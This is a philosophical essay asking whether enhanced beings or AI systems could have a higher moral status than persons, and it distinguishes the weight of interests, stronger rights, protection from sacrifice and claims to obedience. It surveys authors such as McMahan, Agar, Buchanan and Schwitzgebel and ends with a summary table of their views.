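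Conversely, having stronger rights gives hardly any reason to think that a being's interests matter more. Customs officers may not open an ambassador's diplomatic bag, but nobody infers that her headaches matter more than theirs. Her right comes from a treaty, but the inference would be no better if she had been born with it. Similarly, S could have an unusually strong right to keep its thoughts private but no better claim than P to the tablet.

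### From stronger rights to sacrificing persons

If killing a supra-person is harder to justify than killing a person, may we kill a person to save supra-persons? In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) supposes for the sake of argument that we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He then finds it not implausible that we could kill her to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 persons, or even 2,000.

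In the first pair of numbers, saving 900 supra-persons justifies as much as saving a thousand persons, so each supra-person's life counts for about 1.11 persons' lives. If that were the only difference, killing a supra-person would be justified only if it saved about 1,110 persons, which is close to McMahan's lower figure of 1,100. The figures of 900 and 1,100 therefore fit the view that supra-persons' lives count for slightly more but have no special protection. The figure of 2,000 is too high for that view, so anyone who accepts it must also think that supra-persons have a stronger right not to be killed.

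Even the extra weight may not be due to status. McMahan stipulates that supra-persons live significantly longer than we do and have a substantially higher capacity for well-being, so they would usually lose more by dying. If each supra-person in danger would lose fifty good years and each person forty-five, saving 900 supra-persons would save as many good years as saving a thousand persons. We could therefore accept the figure of 900 and still think that everyone had the same status.

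A stronger right for S does not by itself make sacrificing P easier to justify. It becomes easier to justify only if the lives of the supra-persons we would save count for more than persons' lives, or if P's protection depends on her rank, as Agar believes.

P might keep that strong protection from harm without having a strong claim to help. Agar observes that the status of lower beings seems to protect them from harm better than it secures benefits for them. Rhesus monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would still object if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for the treatment. Agar expects supra-persons to help us only after they have met all their own needs.

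### Outranking someone

We can say that a being S *outranks* a person P overall if others owe S at least as much as they owe P in every respect, and more in at least one. By this definition, a supra-person outranks a person even if the only extra thing others owe it is greater privacy for its diary.

But a being could be superior in one respect and inferior in another. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, expects radically enhanced people to control their own moods, perhaps through optical fibres in the brain controlled from a smartwatch. A teacher might choose a patient setting before a difficult class. Gray argues that such people would have greater capacities than we do but lower moral status, because they would be less vulnerable. This may confuse having lower moral status with having less at stake, since someone who can switch off her grief has less need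 of comfort. To separate the two, suppose the device's battery has run out and the enhanced person is grieving as badly as an ordinary person. If we should still comfort the ordinary person first, the enhanced person has the weaker claim to help, though she might still have the stronger right to keep others from tampering with her mind.

Suppose S's headaches count twice as much as P's, but we may kill S to save ten others and P only to save a thousand. Neither outranks the other, but they aren't equals either. If they were, raising the weight of S's headaches from 2 to 2.1 times that of P's would put S ahead. It doesn't, because P still has far more protection against being killed.

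Decathlon judges face a similar problem when one athlete runs faster and another throws farther, and they solve it with a table of points. We have no such table for moral status, and we would rarely need an overall score for S and P. A nurse with one tablet only has to know whose headache matters more, and a bystander on a footbridge only has to know whom he may push.

The lack of an overall order does matter for Agar's explanation of why nobody may sacrifice a person to benefit other persons. He says persons are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved. In the mixed case nobody outranks P, but she doesn't outrank or equal S. She keeps her protection if it requires only that nobody rank above her, but loses it if everyone else must rank equal to or below her. Agar can leave this open because he places all beings in a single order, but real beings might not fit into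 one.

Even when S outranks P, we don't know by how much. A weight of 10 gives S a finite advantage, so the claims of enough persons can outweigh S's. If S had absolute priority, no number of persons could outweigh S's claims. A coastguard who gave S absolute priority would have to leave a thousand drowning persons to follow up a one-in-a-billion chance that S was in trouble further along the coast.

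McMahan's objection to absolute prohibitions also counts against absolute priority. If torture is always wrong, he argues, there must be a mildest act that counts as torture and a very slightly milder act that doesn't. We could sometimes justify the milder act to prevent a catastrophe but never the other, although the difference to the victim would be trivial. Similarly, if supra-persons have absolute priority over persons, a being that only just qualifies as a supra-person would take precedence over any number of persons almost exactly like it.

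### Buchanan's ceiling

Buchanan argues that nothing has a higher moral status than a person. His argument starts from what we owe to beings who can be accountable for their reasons. If someone can follow an argument and answer it, others must reason with her and not manipulate her. They need special grounds to coerce her, and they may hold her responsible for what she does. In Buchanan's view we owe none of this to a dog, although its pain still matters. A being that acquires this capacity therefore gains a great deal at once, and Buchanan doesn't see how having more of it, however much more, could make as important a difference.

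In medical consent, for example, a surgeon must explain an operation to P and accept her refusal. S might understand the operation better than the surgeon does, which would shorten the explanation, but it is hard to think of anything more the surgeon would owe S because of this greater ability to understand.

Buchanan therefore accepts the threshold view for persons, which he calls the *moral equality assumption*. As DeGrazia explains in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, Buchanan also claims that accountability for reasons is the only property that matters for having moral status. DeGrazia doubts that the least mature persons are accountable to any significant degree, or that there is a meaningful break between them and the most intelligent animals.

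The argument works best against a claim to obedience. If S and P are accountable to each other, S has to answer to P for its orders, so it can't simply command her. The argument also counts against giving S greater protection from use or stronger basic rights, since Buchanan thinks these come with the capacity that S and P share. It is less clear that the argument rules out giving S's interests extra weight. Dogs have headaches without being accountable for anything, so we can't conclude that two headaches count equally just because both sufferers are accountable. To reach that conclusion, Buchanan has to rely on his further claim that no other property affects status.

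A threshold for weight could differ from the threshold for respect. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson 1999) describes a view called *threshold utilitarianism*, on which the satisfactions of any being above a certain level of cognitive ability count for more. A small child's pleasure in a piece of candy would then matter more than an exactly similar pleasure in a monkey. Someone could accept Buchanan's single threshold for respect and add a second threshold for the weight of pleasures and pains, which S passes and P does not.

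Buchanan's argument also leaves room for much unequal treatment. S may have larger interests than P, deserve more admiration, and have rights that require more competence than P has. According to Gray, Buchanan draws a comparison with card games. Bridge players may leave out people who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game, because those people couldn't contribute. Enhanced people might likewise run an economy in which persons had no useful part, without thinking that persons mattered less. But people excluded from a bridge table can start a game at another one. If supra-persons control all the land and machinery, P may have nowhere else to go, and her equal status would not ensure that she could eat.

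### Why should the line be there?

Stan Husi, whose argument Gray uses against Buchanan, finds it implausible that losing some of a capacity should matter when gaining more of it doesn't. If we take an amount *n* of the capacity away from someone just above the threshold, she drops to a much lower status, but if we add *n*, her status stays the same. Husi thinks we would need compelling reasons to believe in such an asymmetry.

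On Buchanan's view, gaining or losing reasoning ability changes a being's moral status only if the being crosses the threshold for personhood. A brilliant judge could lose some of her reasoning ability and remain a person, and a chimpanzee might become a person by gaining some. Many ordinary thresholds work this way. A climber who needs thirty metres of rope to reach the ground is stuck with twenty-nine, but no better off with ninety than with thirty-one. This is clear because we know how far away the ground is. Buchanan still has to show that the ability to exchange reasons is also something one can have enough of.

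Arneson illustrates the demand by imagining that height determines moral status and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, someone seven feet tall can reasonably ask why the last foot doesn't count. Arneson thinks the American philosopher John Rawls leaves a similar question unanswered. Rawls gives equal basic rights to everyone who has at least a minimum capacity for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice. But people differ in how committed they are to fairness and how well they work out what is fair. Rawls doesn't specify where the minimum lies or why differences above it should have no effect.

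One could avoid the question by finding a property that doesn't come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons, unlike other beings, want some of their desires to move them to act and others not to, as when a smoker wants his desire to quit to overcome his desire to smoke. Arneson replies by imagining a species of deer that, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its usual desire to graze. The deer would have a desire about a desire without any reflection, and it seems absurd to call it a person for that reason. Arneson also imagines creatures who reason well and nearly always do what they think best, so they never form desires about their desires. S might be like this. If Frankfurt's proposal also settled who had rights, S would rank below the smoker because it had never needed to form such desires.

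Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, instead explains why differences above the threshold don't matter by appealing to a basic moral attitude that we owe human beings because they have moral status. This may help Buchanan, because if the attitude is a willingness to take someone seriously as a source of claims, we can't owe S twice as much of it as we owe P. But a believer in supra-persons could say that we owe S some further attitude, and we would then have to decide whether that attitude was a moral one or more like awe.

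The exact position of a threshold matters less if crossing it changes little. The article *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a "moderate discontinuity view", on which thresholds mark moderate rather than radical shifts in moral status. If this is true of every threshold, it would be true of one between P and S. S might then have an advantage as small as the one in McMahan's example of 900 lives, and P would have little reason to fear being treated as we treat sheep.

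### Agar's induction

Agar argues that there are probably levels of moral status above ours. We know of three levels, because rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. There is no limit to how good a being could get at practical reasoning, just as there is none to how good it could get at mathematics, so he thinks it would be surprising if there were no higher level. He admits that three cases are few, but notes that people who infer that intelligent life exists beyond Earth have only one.

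If we leave out the rocks, Agar can generalise only from the step from sheep to persons. The step from rocks to sheep is also quite different, since it adds pains that count morally, whereas the step from sheep to persons adds the ability to make promises, refuse consent and demand explanations. We therefore can't tell from this sequence whether a being above us would have pains that matter more, stronger rights or something else.

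Agar thinks that since we may be unable to understand the higher levels, we should defer to beings who can. It still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. On the same grounds, he thinks we should believe sincere and much cleverer beings if they told us that they had a higher status. But mathematicians don't gain at anyone's expense when we believe them about 0.99 recurring, whereas S would gain a great deal if we believed that it outranks us. Sincerity is not much of a safeguard, because plenty of slave-owners sincerely believed that some people were natural slaves.

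### Would respect for persons demote them?

DeGrazia argued against the Respect Model that its defenders should accept a level of moral status above persons. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further and argues that they are committed to ranking supra-persons above us. He grants, with Buchanan, that nothing can have more than full moral status. Beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full status, those with rudimentary capacities have partial status, and those with neither have none. If supra-persons existed, their capacities would count as sophisticated and ours as rudimentary, so they would have full status and we would drop to partial status, alongside other sentient animals.

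In this argument, "rudimentary" first describes what a being can do, such as feel pain without being able to plan or reason, and later describes how its capacities compare with the best available. But a girl who can read doesn't become illiterate because a professor of literature reads better. If P's capacities were enough for full status before S arrived, Terrill needs a reason to think they no longer are.

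Terrill also defines supra-persons as beings with a higher status than mere persons. A defender of the Respect Model can agree that we should respect any such beings accordingly, but deny that enhancement could ever produce one. Terrill anticipates this objection and replies that the model's own principles require us to respect the worth of more sophisticated minds. Failing to do so, he says, would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic. That would insult her, but we can avoid the insult by acknowledging her ability, without giving her a stronger right to life.

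Terrill advises people who fear demotion to strengthen protections now for beings of partial status. P would then have less to lose if supra-persons ever put her in the same category as cows. The advice could be good even if his argument fails, since the cows would benefit either way.

### Persons who feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's later view that two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, are necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. They argue that neither power requires sentience. An AI system that felt nothing could therefore, in principle, be a person with the same moral status as us, although they don't think any present system has both powers.

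Such a machine would have no headaches to weigh against P's. But it could make promises and hold others to theirs, and P might wrong it by breaking a promise to it. It would be her equal in some respects and not comparable to her in others. This also shows that the four meanings can have very different grounds. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a being can have the full rights of a person without being able to suffer, so we shouldn't expect a greater capacity for suffering to bring greater rights.

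Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a machine roughly comparable to an ordinary human in the relevant respects could qualify as a full and equal member. A superintelligent machine would be one too, but nobody can be a fuller member than that. Arneson's question applies here as well. A machine might have a steadier sense of justice than any human, and we would still need to know why the extra steadiness made no difference.

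Beings of equal status could still be owed different treatment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, rejecting the account, or giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons while rethinking what persons of such different kinds would owe one another. Humans and machines differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate. A machine might therefore have some rights that P lacks, and lack some that she has, even if neither has higher status.

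### More of the same, or something new

Schwitzgebel describes two ways a single, countable being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already matters in humans, or it might have a quality that humans lack.

The quantitative route depends on what we think matters. If pleasure and pain matter, a being with vastly more of them is only a super-beneficiary. If rationality matters, a more rational being would probably gain stronger rights and greater protection rather than extra weight, because P's ability to reason gives her a claim to a say in what others do to her. Schwitzgebel's other candidate is the ability to flourish in friendship, work, play and imaginative thought. A being with a much greater ability to flourish would lose more by being killed, imprisoned or bored, but that is again a difference in stakes.

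Schwitzgebel also points out that we don't normally use these qualities to rank people. We don't think that a woman who feels every joy and disappointment intensely deserves more consideration than her even-tempered sister, or that creative playmates deserve more than dull ones. He suggests that a being might escape this objection by having so much more of a quality that it became different in kind. But the being's higher status would then come from a new ability, which is a qualitative difference rather than a difference in amount.

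On that route, S has some property Z that we can't conceive of. Schwitzgebel compares us to sea turtles, which could never understand cryptocurrency. Turtles may matter because they can feel pleasure and pain, and humans may matter more because they can also consider ethical norms and follow them. Z would be another reason of this general kind for S to matter more. McMahan makes a similar suggestion in his reply to Buchanan. He suspects that having our existing capacities to a greater degree would not give anyone a higher status, but thinks that enhancing several of them together might produce new capacities that would.

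Someone who thinks that only one property matters, as Buchanan does, can reject this route at once. Pluralists have no clear reason to think that humans have every property that matters, so they can't dismiss it so quickly. But even if an unknown property Z exists, we can't tell which kind of superiority it would bring. Humans have some rights because they follow norms, such as a right to have others keep their promises, and turtles don't have weaker versions of those rights. By analogy, Z might give S claims of a type that we can't imagine without making its headaches matter any more. P could then know that S had higher status and still toss a coin to decide who gets the tablet.

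### Doing without the word

Some philosophers would say that this question is badly worded. In *The Status of Moral Status* (2011), Benjamin Sachs considers the possibilities that someone's moral status is a further fact about them, that it is not, and that people who mention it are really expressing an attitude. He argues that in each case we could say the same thing more clearly in other words, and that we should stop using the term. The book chapter *Moral Status* gives an example. Instead of saying that dogs have moral status, we could say that moral agents have obligations about how they treat dogs, based on the dogs' interests.

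Shepherd, in *Preliminaries*, keeps the term "moral status" but treats it as a kind of placeholder for reasons to treat a being in certain ways. He denies that status is a separate factor that secures uniform treatment for everyone who has it. Ball and Sachs, in *Scepticism about moral superiority*, raise a related objection to a familiar argument from human intelligence to human superiority. They think the idea of moral superiority is dubious, and that the obvious ways of restating the argument without it try to draw a moral conclusion directly from the facts. Someone who argues that S's headache matters more than P's because S is cleverer does the same.

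If we translate "S has higher moral status than P" in this way, we get up to four separate claims about what others owe S and P. None of them entails the rest, so using one term for all of them can mislead us. This fits Oscar Horta's worry that talk of status distorts our judgement of particular cases. For example, a hospital that has good reason to give S stronger rights over its own medical records might also start treating S's broken ankle first, because staff have heard that S is the higher being.

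The word would be more useful if the four kinds of superiority had a common cause. A doctor who sees the white spots of measles in a child's mouth can predict a rash, because the same virus causes both. Similarly, if one property of S explained why its pains mattered more, why its rights were stronger, why we mustn't use it and why P must obey it, then evidence for any of these would be evidence for the others. Nobody has yet identified such a property. The ability to reason is a promising source of rights, but it doesn't explain well why a being's pains would matter more, and neither reasoning nor feeling seems to give anyone a right to obedience.

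Until someone finds a common cause, it helps to know what each author means by higher status. The table below gives the main authors' meanings, none of which is a claim to obedience.

| Author | What higher status mainly means | Could a being have a higher status than a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan | Heavier weight for equal interests, and stronger claims in distribution | Yes |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Heavier weight, or a distinct set of duties | Possibly |
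| Schwitzgebel | Greater consideration and priority over humans | Possibly |
| Douglas | Interests that matter more; elsewhere, less liability to permissible harm | Leaves it open |
| DeGrazia | On the Respect Model, greater protection from use for the general good | Yes on that model, but not on the Interests Model he prefers |
| Nozick | Greater protection from sacrifice | Leaves it open |
| McMahan | Greater protection from sacrifice; in later work, also a stronger reason to relieve suffering | Finds it plausible |
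| Clarke and Savulescu | Priority in rescue and greater protection from sacrifice | Possibly |
| Agar | Stronger claims to benefits and less eligibility for harm | Probably |
| Terrill | Greater immunity from sacrifice | Yes, if the Respect Model is true and supra-persons exist |
| Gray | Stronger claims for the more vulnerable | Expects enhanced beings to have a lower status |
| Buchanan | The respect due to beings who are accountable for reasons | Doubts it |
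| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Being a full and equal source of claims | Their account has no higher level |
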